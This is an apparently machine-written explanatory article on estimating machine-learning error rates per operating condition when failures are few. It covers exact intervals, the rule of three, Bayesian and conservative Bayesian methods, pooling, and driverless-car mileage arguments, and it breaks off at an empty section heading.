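# Splitting a model's error rate by operating condition when failures are few

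## Error rates by operating condition, and what small counts can show

A machine-learning model's error rate is the share of cases in which it gives a wrong output. Developers usually report it as one number from one test set, but models fail more often in some conditions than in others. A camera system that finds pedestrians well at noon may miss many of them in fog, and a language model may handle everyday questions but fail on an unusual type of input. Engineers who have to argue that a system is safe therefore often report a separate error rate for each condition, such as clear days or rainy nights.

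Good models fail rarely, which makes their error rates hard to split by operating condition. A test set of ten thousand cases may contain only a couple of dozen failures, and when an engineer divides these by condition, some conditions have two or three and others have none. People who assess these systems have different statistical answers to how far a rate based on so few failures can be trusted.

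### Demands, cells and mixes

In reliability engineering, a *demand* is one occasion on which a system must give a correct output. For a pedestrian detector, a demand is one pedestrian to detect. For a language model, it may be one question to answer, or a whole billing dispute to settle over several turns. A *failure* is a demand on which the output falls short of a standard that someone has to define. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, separates the failure from the procedure for judging it, because the procedure can miss failures and mark acceptable outputs as wrong. Such mistakes matter a good deal when failures are few. If labellers wrongly mark one correct output in a thousand as a failure, a test of 10,000 demands will record about ten false failures, and there may be only 25 real ones.

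An *operating condition* is a describable circumstance of use, such as rain at night or a type of input. The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the makers intend the system to work, and their safety claim covers only those conditions. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) gives the term legal force for driverless cars, and under it an ODD can include limits on environment, geography and time of day. Draft worldwide rules required manufacturers to describe the weather and lighting in which a vehicle may drive itself, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary by the law firm Sidley. A United Nations forum adopted the first such rules in June, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). In aviation, *Data-centric Operational Design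 Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, by Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, describes an ODD by its parameters, the range of values each may take and, where relevant, how often those values occur.

An operational design domain (ODD) is usually too varied for one error rate to describe, so assessors divide it into *cells* and give each cell its own rate. The cells form a *partition*, meaning that they do not overlap and together cover all permitted uses. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026), a method for assessing machine-learning components in safety-relevant systems, forms cells by combining conditions. Rain (yes or no), wind (high or low) and time (day or night) give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cells. Each further yes-or-no condition doubles the number of cells, so five conditions make 32 and ten make 1,024, but the number of failures in the test set stays the same.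 With 25 failures and five conditions, at least seven cells have no failures. Herd and colleagues acknowledge this problem and expect that a realistic ODD with dozens of conditions would leave many cells with hardly any data.

Ideally, a cell is *homogeneous*, meaning that every demand in it has about the same chance of failure. Real cells only approximate this. Within "night", for instance, a detector may do much worse on people in dark clothing.

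A cell also has to be one that live demands can be sorted into. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, tested language models that read a chemical's official hazard statements off a web page, and sorted the chemicals by whether the official record lists one statement or several. This works for test cases but not for live demands, because the record is the answer the model has to find. They point this out, and suggest that sorting a real log would require a stand-in such as the size of the molecule.

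The *operating mix* of a partition is the share of real-use demands that falls in each cell. The reliability literature calls this the operational profile. The *test mix* is the share of test demands in each cell. The two can differ a lot because testers collect whatever demands they can get.

### The overall rate is a weighted sum

Write pᵢ for the chance of failure on a demand in cell i, and wᵢ for that cell's share of the operating mix. The shares add up to one, and a random demand in use falls in exactly one cell, so the overall chance of failure is

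R = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … = Σ wᵢpᵢ

This is the *overall rate*. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses the same sum for a classifier's misclassification rate, and Tunctürk and colleagues use it for systems of several language models. Each cell contributes only its share multiplied by its rate to the total. Zhao gives a related, simple calculation for faults in ordinary software, in which removing a hundred faults that each cause a failure once in 5,000 years prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes one every five years prevents 0.2.

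An invented pedestrian detector will serve as the example from here on. It meets 10,000 test demands and misses 25 pedestrians.

| Cell | Test demands | Failures | Cell rate | Test mix | Operating mix | Operating mix × cell rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 6,000 | 6 | 0.1% | 60% | 40% | 0.04% |
| Clear night | 2,500 | 10 | 0.4% | 25% | 30% | 0.12% |
| Rain by day | 1,200 | 6 | 0.5% | 12% | 20% | 0.10% |
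| Rain or fog at night | 300 | 3 | 1.0% | 3% | 10% | 0.10% |
| All | 10,000 | 25 | 0.25% | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |

Weighting the cell rates by the test mix gives the raw test rate, 25 in 10,000 or 0.25%. Weighting the same cell rates by the operating mix gives 0.36%. Over a million pedestrians, that is 3,600 misses, compared with 2,500 at the raw rate.

There is reason to expect the gap to run in this direction. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that statistical learning tends to achieve a low average error by doing better on common cases and worse on rare ones, so error rates climb when rare cases become common. Its example is a medical imaging system trained on a university hospital's patients and then used at another hospital with many veterans or rural patients. For the same reason, a test set full of easy, common cases will tend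 to understate a model's error rate.

The operating mix is also an estimate, or sometimes just an assumption. Tunctürk and colleagues had no usage log, so they assumed that 20% of demands would involve chemicals with one hazard statement. When they let that share range from 5% to 35%, the range of failure rates for their voting system widened from 0.026 to 0.038. In their case, the limited test evidence mattered more than uncertainty about the mix, though that need not hold elsewhere.

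### Intervals for small counts

The cell rates in the table are only what one test happened to return. If n demands are independent and each has the same chance p of failure, the number of failures X follows the binomial distribution:

P(X = x) = C(n, x) pˣ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose which x of the n demands fail. The same formula holds for a cell that is not homogeneous, provided the testers draw its demands at random as they would occur in use; p is then the cell's average rate. What such a cell lacks is a figure that fits each of its demands, or one that survives a change in the blend of demands inside it.

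The exact binomial interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, contains the values of p that are compatible with the observed count. The upper end of a 95% interval is the rate at which the observed count or a lower one would have a 2.5% chance of occurring. The lower end is the rate at which the observed count or a higher one would have the same chance. *Clopper-Pearson* intervals contain the true rate in at least 95% of repeated tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) notes that they are often somewhat wider than they need to be.

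For the whole test, 25 failures in 10,000 demands give an interval from about 0.16% to 0.37%. For rain or fog at night, 3 in 300 give about 0.2% to 2.9%. The upper limit is a little over twice the lower limit in the first interval and fourteen times the lower limit in the second. This ratio depends mostly on the number of failures, not the number of demands. Three failures in 3,000 demands would give roughly 0.02% to 0.29%, a much lower rate with the same fourteen-fold ratio between the limits.

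The estimates for the middle cells are only slightly better. The error rate is about 0.19% to 0.73% on clear nights and 0.18% to 1.1% in daytime rain, so the test doesn't show which condition is riskier. The weighted total has a standard error (the typical size of its sampling error) of about 0.08 percentage points, compared with 0.05 for the raw test figure. Half of the weighted total's variance comes from the 300 demands at night in rain or fog.

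Many people use a quicker formula, the Wald interval, which is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), but it works poorly when failures are few. For 3 failures in 300 cases, it runs from −0.1% to 2.1%, even though an error rate can't be negative. With no failures, it shrinks to a single point at zero. It falls short even for proportions near the middle of the range, which are easier to handle. In simulations from *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) with true proportions between 0.5 and 0.7 and fewer than 50 cases, a nominal 95% interval often contained the true proportion only about 92.5% of the time.

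Small counts can still show that an error rate is high, though showing that one is low takes far more cases. Herd and colleagues tested a pedestrian detector on real driving images, where it found 16,101 people and missed 8,549, a miss rate of 35%. In fog at dawn or dusk there were only 22 people, and it missed 17. The exact interval for the miss rate in that condition runs from about 55% to 92%, so even its lower end is far above the overall rate. Herd and colleagues class the condition among those where recall looks adequate but the evidence is thin. That seems too generous, because the detector is plainly poor there on these numbers. The one real reservation is that several of the 22 people may have been in the same image, in which case they are not independent demands.

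### When a cell has no failures

The night cell of the running example can be split again into rain (280 demands, 3 failures) and fog (20 demands, no failures). The observed failure rate in fog is zero, but 20 demands are too few to show that the true rate is zero, so we need another estimate.

Suppose the true rate is p. The chance that a single demand passes is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent demands all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Now look for the rate at which a clean run would be just unusual enough to doubt, say with a chance of 5%:

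(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model makes no errors in n independent trials, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its error rate is the rate that would give a 5% chance of that result. Any higher rate would make the result less likely. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive this bound for small drug trials in which no patient comes to harm. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/n when n is large, which medical statisticians call the rule of three.

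For fog, n = 20 and the bound is 13.9%, so the clean record is compatible with a detector that misses one in eight pedestrians in fog. A detector that misses one in ten would get through 20 demands without a failure about 12% of the time, and one that misses one in twenty would do so about 36% of the time. The clean record in fog therefore shows almost nothing, and it does not show that fog is safer than rain. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces this warning to a 1983 discussion by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

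Testers can also use the formula to find how many clean demands a claim needs. Carter and Woolson give the example of a cancer drug that can permanently damage the hearing of up to 31% of patients. If seven patients take an added protective treatment and none loses hearing, the investigators can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate is below 31%. Lower rates require far more demands. Showing with 95% confidence that the fog rate is below 1% takes 299 clean demands, about fifteen times as many as the test has. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 at the same confidence takes 2,995, as *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) calculates for false alarms in a detector of AI-written text. The formula applies only if testers fix the number of demands in advance, rather than watching the results and stopping when the record looks good.

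Independence can fail without anyone noticing. In the chemical-hazard test, the best model had no failures in 20 runs on substances with a single hazard statement, the same count as the fog cell. The 20 runs were ten repeats on each of two substances. If repeats on the same substance always gave the same result, there would be only two independent demands, and the bound would be 78%. Tunctürk and colleagues warn that their ranges are probably too narrow for this reason. The same doubt would apply to 20 pedestrians from one foggy street on one morning.

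### Updating a belief by counting

The other common approach starts with a belief about the unknown rate and uses the test results to revise it. The belief is usually represented by a *Beta distribution*, one of a family of curves over the rates from 0 to 1. Beta(a, b) has a height at rate p proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹ and a mean of a/(a + b). One can read a as a count of failures and b as a count of successes.

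A Beta prior is attractive because it is easy to update. If each demand fails with probability p, the probability of f failures in n demands is proportional to pᶠ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᶠ, which has the same form as the Beta density. Bayes' rule multiplies the two, so Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + f, b + n − f), with the failures added to a and the successes added to b. These counts need not be whole numbers. When Herd and colleagues' method gives a demand an 80% chance of belonging to one cell and a 20% chance of belonging to another, it adds 0.8 of the result to the first cell's tally and 0.2 to the second's.

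Beta(1, 1) is flat and treats every rate as equally plausible beforehand. After 20 clean demands in fog it becomes Beta(1, 21), with a mean of 4.5% and a 95% chance that the rate is below 13.3%. This is close to the 13.9% above because the ends of a Clopper-Pearson interval are also points on Beta curves, as the formulas in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) show. The 13.3% is a bound on the fog rate that holds with 95% probability given the starting belief, while the 13.9% comes from a procedure that needs no such belief and gives a correct bound in at least 95% of repeated tests.

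The starting belief matters more when there is less data. Changing it to Beta(1, 99), which amounts to having already seen one failure in a hundred demands, barely moves the clear-day estimate, from 0.117% to 0.115%. In fog, the same change lowers the mean from 4.5% to 0.8% and the 95% limit from 13.3% to 2.5%, even though no more pedestrians were observed. Herd and colleagues saw the same pattern on real images. Switching from a pessimistic starting belief to an optimistic one moved the estimated detection rate from 0.6499 to 0.6503 on clear days, and from 0.22 to 0.28 in fog at dawn or dusk.

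### Bias against variance

A coarse partition, with few cells, gives each rate plenty of data but lumps together demands of unequal risk. The rate is therefore wrong for many of those demands, and more data will not correct this bias. A fine partition, with many cells, fits each rate to its own condition, but the rates have high variance because each rests on so few failures that a second test of the same size might give a very different figure.

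The best number of cells depends on the size of the test set, among other things. For any given partition, assessors take one of three positions, and the fog cell is where they differ most:

- Full pooling estimates one rate from all the data, so fog gets 0.25% like everything else.
- No pooling estimates each cell from its own data alone, so fog gets zero failures in 20 and a bound of 13.9%.
- Partial pooling lets fog borrow evidence from the other cells, which pulls its estimate towards their average (*shrinkage*).

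## The case for one overall error rate

Many safety claims are about totals, such as how many pedestrians a fleet of cars will miss in a year. These claims need only the overall rate R, which an assessor can estimate without defining any cells. The assessor draws n demands at random from real use, counts the failures X and reports X/n. This is a sound estimate of the overall rate even for a detector that fails ten times as often in some conditions as in others, as long as the test demands come from the operating mix.

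### Differences between cells are already in the error bar

If each test demand is an independent random draw from the operating mix, its chance of failure is R, and the expected number of failures in n demands is nR. X/n is therefore an unbiased estimate of R, meaning that its average over many repeated tests would be the true rate. This holds even if the cells have different failure rates.

The error bar might seem more doubtful, because the binomial formula gives every demand the same chance of failure, and a detector that is nearly perfect at noon and poor in fog plainly doesn't behave that way. The law of total variance removes the doubt. It splits the variance of a quantity into the average variance within groups and the variance between the groups' averages. Score a demand 1 if it fails and 0 if it passes, and the law gives

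R(1 − R) = Σ wᵢpᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − R)²

Chance within the cells contributes Σ wᵢpᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and differences between cells contribute Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − R)². The pᵢ² terms cancel when these are added, leaving R(1 − R). Dividing by n gives the variance of X/n. The usual formula R(1 − R)/n therefore already includes the variation between cells, so ignoring the cells does not by itself understate the uncertainty in the overall figure.

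In the running example, differences between cells account for only 0.2% of the variance per demand, even though the cell rates range from 0.1% to 1%. This calculation treats the four rates in the table as the true ones and uses the 40/30/20/10 operating mix, which gives a total variance of 0.00359 per demand. When failures are rare, nearly all the uncertainty comes from whether a particular demand happens to fail. A test of 10,000 demands from the operating mix would have a standard error of 0.06 percentage points. The weighted total from the actual test has a standard error of 0.08 percentage points, about the same as a test of 5,400 demands from the operating mix.

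Random sampling also works without a list of conditions, because the identity holds for every partition, including those nobody has thought of. The detector may be bad at spotting people behind umbrellas, a condition missing from an assessor's table of weather and light. A random sample will still contain such people about as often as they appear on the street, so the detector's failures to spot them will be counted in the right proportion.

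The draws must be independent in both their cell and their outcome. Suppose the 10,000 pedestrians come from twenty filming sessions of 500 each, and the light and weather stay the same throughout a session. The test has then sampled the conditions only twenty times, so the between-cell part of the variance is multiplied by 500. The total variance doubles, and the standard error rises from 0.060 to 0.085 percentage points. The ordinary formula understates the standard error on such data. Calculating it from the differences between sessions corrects this and still requires no separate rate for each condition.

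### A clean test with unlike cells

Safety engineers often aim for a test with no failures, and the argument for pooling also applies in that case. In *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) applied it to the systems that shut down a nuclear reactor when something goes wrong, where the operating conditions are types of plant incident. At Britain's Sizewell B power station, engineers ran 5,000 simulated demands on the computer-based protection system to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000. The industrial standard IEC 61508 has a formula for such tests, but it assumes that each type of incident makes up the same share of demands in testing as in operation. Bishop and Povyakalo derived a bound that holds when those shares differ.

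Take any set of cell rates. The chance that all nᵢ demands in cell i pass is (1 − pᵢ) to the power nᵢ, and the product over all the cells is the chance of a clean test. Keep only those sets of rates for which this chance is at least 5%. Since (1 − p)ⁿ is never larger than e⁻ⁿᵖ, every set that remains satisfies

n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + … ≤ ln 20 ≈ 3

The left-hand side is the number of failures one would have expected the test to produce. A clean record is therefore compatible with at most three expected failures, divided among the cells in any way. Each expected failure placed in cell i adds wᵢ/nᵢ to the overall rate, so the overall rate is highest when all three go to the cell where that ratio is largest:

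R ≤ 3 × max(wᵢ/nᵢ)

When the mixes match, the ratio is 1/n in every cell and the bound is 3/n, the same bound that the rule of three gives for one undivided test. This bound holds however much the cells differ.

Suppose the 10,000 demands in the running example had produced no failures. If the test mix matched the operating mix, the bound on the overall rate would be 0.03%. With the 40/30/20/10 operating mix, rain or fog at night accounts for 10% of use but only 300 test demands. Its operating share is 3.3 times its test share, the largest ratio for any condition, and this raises the bound to 0.1%. Bishop and Povyakalo describe such a loss as a smaller test. Here, the ratio reduces the 10,000 demands to 3,000 relevant ones, which include all 300 from rainy or foggy nights but only 1,200 of the 6,000 from clear days.

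Bounding each cell separately gives a looser overall bound. The four cell bounds are 0.05%, 0.12%, 0.25% and 1.0%, and weighting them by the operating mix gives 0.21%, about twice the joint bound. The extra caution is unnecessary, because if all four rates were at their limits, the chance of a test with no failures would be about 1 in 160,000. The gap also grows with every split. When the test and operating mixes match, combining the separate bounds gives 0.12% for four cells and 0.96% for 32, while the joint bound stays at 0.03%.

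The joint bound is highly sensitive to a mismatch between the mix of demands in testing and the mix in real use. In Bishop and Povyakalo's worked example, a system passes 3,000 tests in five classes of demand, with only six tests in the rarest class. The 95% bound is 0.1% if the mixes match. If the rare class makes up 10.2% of real demands instead of 0.2%, the exact bound rises to 4.0%. Their simple formula gives a conservative 5.1%. An older formula by Ehrenberger, which spreads the risk over all the classes, gives 0.2%, which greatly understates the bound.

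### The mileage problem

The best-known calculation with a pooled rate is in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), which treats each mile as a demand and each death as a failure. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the zero-failure formula, self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher than that. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

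Cars that sometimes kill people need far more test miles than cars that never do. If a car's death rate were close to that of human drivers, estimating it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. If the car were 20% safer than human drivers, an 80% chance of showing the difference would take about 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release. Less severe events are much easier to study, since 1.6 million miles without a crash would be enough to show that a car's crash rate is no higher than the reported human rate.

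These totals pool miles from motorways and side streets, in sunshine and snow. Kalra and Paddock used the national death rate because they were considering cars that can drive wherever a person can, and they note that a more limited car would need a different benchmark. Pooling keeps the target lower. A developer would need 2.75 billion miles without a death to show that each of ten conditions separately met the human death rate.

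The distances no longer look impossible. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company that grew out of that project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. But the 275 million miles must be free of deaths, and the car and its pattern of use must stay the same throughout. A comparison with human drivers also depends on where and when each group drives.

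On a system-safety mailing list, Derek Jones called the idea of a 400-year test silly, since 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking what one can show before allowing mass operation, and a fleet of that size is mass operation. He agrees that the calculation is normally wrong to assume that the car and its use stay the same, but he still finds it useful as a check, because a claim that fails under the best possible conditions is certainly too optimistic.

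### Conservative Bayesian inference

Kalra and Paddock's calculation gives no credit for anything known about the car before it reaches the road. Bayesian inference can give that credit, but a full starting belief, such as a Beta curve, asserts much more than an assessor usually knows, which matters when failures are few. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply a method called *conservative Bayesian inference*, which asks only for a few beliefs that the assessor can defend. In their example there are three numbers:

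- the engineering goal ε, a death rate of 1.09 per 10 billion miles, a hundred times better than human drivers
- the confidence θ, held before road testing, that the car meets this goal
- a floor of 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile, since even a car with perfect software can lose a tyre

Evidence for θ might come from simulation, or from a simple backup system that can stop the car and that engineers can verify by conventional means.

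Infinitely many starting beliefs fit these statements. The method finds the one that leaves the least confidence in the claim after the test. Here the claim is that the car's death rate is at most p, the human rate. For a clean record, one can find the worst case by hand. A share θ of the belief must lie at or below ε, and it helps the claim least when all of it sits at ε, where a clean record is less likely than at any lower rate. The remaining 1 − θ hurts the claim most just above p, because a car there is too dangerous to satisfy the claim but has the best chance of a lucky clean record. After n miles without a death, Bayes' rule gives

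confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Setting this to 95% and solving for the mileage gives, very nearly,

n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the goal is met needs 69 million miles of driving, while one who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million. The classical figure of 275 million corresponds to a starting confidence of about 50%, so the method can require more or less driving than the classical approach.

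The figure of 69 million is less impressive than it sounds because this assessor was already 90% sure that the car was a hundred times safer than a human driver. The driving only raises the guaranteed confidence that the car is as safe as a human driver from 90% to 95%. Strigini, a co-author of the work, similarly says of such results that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on the confidence one had before it. Under this method, no amount of driving can support a claim that the death rate is below ε, because the assessor's stated beliefs give no reason to trust one.

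After a single death, the assessor who began at 90% would need about 1.6 billion miles to support the same claim by Zhao and colleagues' formula, up from 69 million. The classical requirement rises only from 275 million to about 435 million. The assessor's requirement rises more because the worst case now places the good car at the floor, where a death is almost impossible, so the death counts heavily against the good car. Much of the increase depends on the floor, which nobody can measure precisely and which has no effect after a clean record. With a floor of 10⁻¹² instead of 10⁻¹⁵, the assessor's requirement falls to about 920 million miles.

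These assessments are also conservative only for a specific claim, because the worst starting belief for one claim is not the worst for another. Zhao and colleagues show that reusing a starting belief for a different claim gives results that are too optimistic. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) finds the worst case for a different claim, that the software will handle the next m demands without failure. The assessor can state a confidence for any number of ranges of the failure rate, and as the ranges become finer, the result approaches that of ordinary Bayesian inference.

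### What pooling needs, and what it leaves out

All of these results require that the test demands represent real use and that the mix of conditions does not change afterwards. The test must match both each listed cell's share of real use and the mix of conditions within each cell. In the running example, 20 of the 300 test demands from rainy or foggy nights are in fog. If fog made up half of that cell's real use, treating fog as a separate cell would raise the clean-test bound on the overall rate from 0.1% to 0.75%.

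A move to new surroundings is harder still, since the assessor may not know the new mix of conditions at all. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death in one city and is about to start in another. If the assessor is certain that the new city is no more dangerous, the old miles are enough. At 99% certainty, the car needs another 19 million miles without a death in the new city to support the same claim. At 80%, it needs 170 million, more than twice what the first city required, because the strong belief about the engineering goal applied only to the first city.

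Independence between demands is also an assumption, and Salako and Muhammad point to earlier work in which small departures from it had a significant effect. An assessor can include doubt about independence in the calculation, as Salako and Zhao (2022) do in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* to derive conservative bounds for tests with no failures.

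Even an exact overall error rate does not show which condition is dangerous. The reliability researcher Peter Popov has criticized black-box inference, which uses only totals. A detector that misses 0.36% of pedestrians in every condition has the same overall rate as one that misses 3.6% on rainy or foggy nights and none at any other time. A rare condition can hide an even higher miss rate. If a detector handles 10,000 demands without a failure, and the mix of conditions in testing matches the mix in use, the upper bound on its overall error rate is 0.03%. It could still miss a quarter of all pedestrians in a condition that accounts for one demand in a thousand.

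## The case for a separate error rate in each condition

An overall error rate applies only to the mix of conditions in which testers measured it. Separate rates still apply if the mix changes, provided the model performs the same way within each condition. They also show where failures happen, so the makers can test more in those conditions or rule out using the model there.

### When the mix changes

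The mix of conditions can change even if the model and the place stay the same. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a driverless car that works the same city streets all year, where difficult situations make up 14% of what the car meets in autumn and winter and 9% in spring and summer. The mix can also differ between users at the same moment. Zhao points out that two people running the same program can face different chances of failure, because one of them keeps giving it inputs that trigger a fault.

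An assessor who has cell rates can recalculate the overall rate, R = Σ wᵢpᵢ, for a new operating mix by changing only the weights. Suppose that winter changes the pedestrian detector's mix from 40/30/20/10 to 20/30/20/30, so that rain or fog at night makes up 30% of use. The overall rate would rise from 0.36% to 0.54%, and the assessor can calculate this before winter. An assessor who has only the overall rate cannot. Cell rates also show how high the overall rate could go, because no mix can raise it above the worst cell's rate, which is 1.0% in this example.

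The new figure is less certain than the old one, with a standard error of 0.18 percentage points instead of 0.08. About 90% of its variance comes from the 300 test demands in rain or fog at night. Reweighting tends to be least precise when use shifts towards conditions with little test data.

Pooled methods can also apply evidence from one condition to a new one, as Zhao and colleagues did for a car moving to a second city. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues do the same for seasons, because they object to the usual choice between reusing all the old evidence and discarding it. Their assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous than winter. After 200 summer situations without a failure, the assessor can be at least 84.4% confident that the summer failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Adding 1,000 winter situations without a failure raises this to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer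 situations would.

With separate rates, data from a rainy night in winter would count in full towards the rate for rainy nights in summer. This makes much better use of old evidence, but it assumes that rainy nights are equally risky in both seasons. If winter rain comes with dirty headlamps and pedestrians in dark coats, the rate for rainy nights will change with the season too.

### Acting on a bad cell

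The makers can also act on a rate for each condition. If they exclude rain or fog at night from the detector's ODD, they give up 10% of its use and avoid 1,000 of the 3,600 misses expected per million pedestrians in the original mix. The overall miss rate on the remaining uses falls from 0.36% to 0.29%.

The evidence for that decision is three failures in 300 demands. The interval for the cell was about 0.2% to 2.9%, so the exclusion might prevent as few as 200 misses per million or as many as 2,900. The car must also notice when it is leaving its permitted conditions and respond safely, for example by stopping, and it could fail to do either.

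The makers could instead collect more data in the weak condition. If a new operating mix gives one condition more weight, they need to test further only in that condition, and the evidence for the others remains valid. With a single overall rate, they may have to repeat the whole assessment.

A safety target for the overall rate can also encourage makers to neglect rare conditions. In *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, Popov (2025) notes that a rational assessor with such a target would concentrate on common conditions. He compares this to the Fukushima nuclear plant, where planners considered a tsunami but thought an extreme one too unlikely to justify a very high seawall. Requiring the safety claim to hold in every condition within the ODD protects people who mostly meet the car in bad weather, but it takes far more testing.

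### A model with separate rates and an uncertain mix

The idea of estimating reliability from separate parts of a program's input is more than thirty years old. In *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures*, Miller, Morell and colleagues (1992) gave Bayesian formulas for software that had passed all its tests, with results that an assessor could adjust when assumptions about the inputs changed. They assumed the mix of operating conditions was known. In *Reliability assessment of service-based software under operational profile uncertainty*, Pietrantuono, Popov and Russo accounted for uncertainty about the mix and tried the method on real web services.

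Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, applies this approach to driverless cars. A demand is one mile of driving and a failure is an accident. His example has five conditions, and a Beta distribution describes the belief about the accident rate in each. He invented the numbers because he could find no public data that recorded both miles and accidents by condition.

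Popov also needs a prior belief about the mix of conditions, whose shares must add up to one. He uses a *Dirichlet distribution*, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two shares. Its parameters work like counts. He starts with 10, 10, 40, 30 and 10, so the expected shares are 10%, 10%, 40%, 30% and 10%, and the belief carries as much weight as 100 miles of driving.

When new driving data arrive, the assessor takes four steps:

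1. Add the miles driven in each condition to that condition's Dirichlet count. Accidents play no part in this step.
2. Update each condition's Beta distribution with its own accidents and accident-free miles.
3. For one possible mix, multiply each condition's uncertain rate by its share and add the results, which gives a distribution for the overall rate.
4. Repeat this for all possible mixes and average the distributions, weighting each mix by its probability.

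The result is a distribution for the overall rate, so the assessor can read off the chance that the rate exceeds any chosen limit. The expected overall rate is simpler to find, because it is the sum of the conditions' expected rates, each weighted by that condition's expected share.

The mix of driving conditions affects the expected accident rate a good deal, even before any driving. Popov compares fixed mixes that differ only in how they divide half of the driving between the worst condition and the best. With 10% of the driving in the worst condition and 40% in the best, the expected accident rate is 0.232% per mile. Swapping those shares raises it to 0.391%, with the same car and the same beliefs about every condition.

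### Why 500 clean miles made the car look worse

Popov then lets five identical cars drive 100 miles each without an accident. The table follows from his starting beliefs and mileage counts.

| Condition | Starting belief | Expected rate before | Clean miles | Expected rate after | Expected share before | Expected share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beta(2, 299) | 0.664% | 127 | 0.467% | 10% | 22.8% |
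| 2 | Beta(2, 800) | 0.249% | 123 | 0.216% | 10% | 22.2% |
| 3 | Beta(2, 1500) | 0.133% | 109 | 0.124% | 40% | 24.8% |
| 4 | Beta(2, 1000) | 0.200% | 76 | 0.186% | 30% | 17.7% |
| 5 | Beta(1, 400) | 0.249% | 65 | 0.215% | 10% | 12.5% |
| Overall | | 0.229% | 500 | 0.245% | 100% | 100% |

The expected error rate falls in every condition, but the overall rate rises from 0.229% to 0.245%. Before the drive, the assessor was 41% confident that the overall rate was at most 0.2%. After the drive, the model with separate rates puts that confidence at 36%, while a pooled model that starts from the same overall belief puts it at 56%.

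The change in the mix causes this. The cars drove about a quarter of their miles in condition 1, the most dangerous, instead of the tenth the assessor had expected. With the condition rates at their starting values, the new mix raises the overall rate to 0.306%. The clean miles then lower it to 0.245%. With the original mix, the clean miles lower the overall rate to 0.195%. The pooled model's expected rate falls to about 0.20%, so apart from the change in mix, the clean miles have nearly the same effect in both models.

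Whether 0.245% is the right figure therefore depends on who chose the routes. If customers drove those miles, the fleet spends more time in dangerous conditions than anyone expected, and the assessor should worry. If test drivers sought out condition 1 because it was dangerous, their miles are not evidence of how customers will drive. The assessor should then keep the expected mix of conditions and report 0.195%, because the higher figure would penalise the maker for testing hard conditions thoroughly.

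Popov also concludes from this example that conservative Bayesian inference is not always conservative, since it gives 54% confidence in the 0.2% limit and his model with separate rates gives 36%. The difference has the same cause. With the mix held fixed, his model would give about 58%, so conservative Bayesian inference would still give the lower confidence. Popov repeats the comparison with two accidents, but the pooled model's figures are the same as for the run without accidents. That must be a mistake, because two accidents should lower the confidence.

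The belief about the mix is also less certain than the update implies. The update treats the 500 miles as independent draws, but they come from only five cars, whose miles in condition 1 ranged from 7 to 45. Tunctürk and colleagues argue that a single Dirichlet belief is rarely defensible when the usage log is short. They fix only the total weight s of the starting belief and let that weight fall on any cell. If m of M logged demands fall in a cell, its expected share lies between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s). With Popov's starting weight of 100 miles, the expected share of condition 1 after the drive lies between 21% and 38%.

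In the sequel, Popov has all the cars send their miles and accidents to the maker, who combines them to estimate the accident rate in each condition. Each car then weights those rates by its own mix of driving conditions. After the same 500 clean miles, a car that drove 45 of its 100 miles in condition 1 has an expected accident rate of 0.257%, compared with 0.189% for one that drove only 7 there. The maker could warn the owners of the cars at greatest risk without recalling the whole fleet. For a new region, it could estimate the mix from human driving there and apply the same condition rates. This method would not help with conditions the fleet has never driven in, such as polar weather.

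### Independence between conditions

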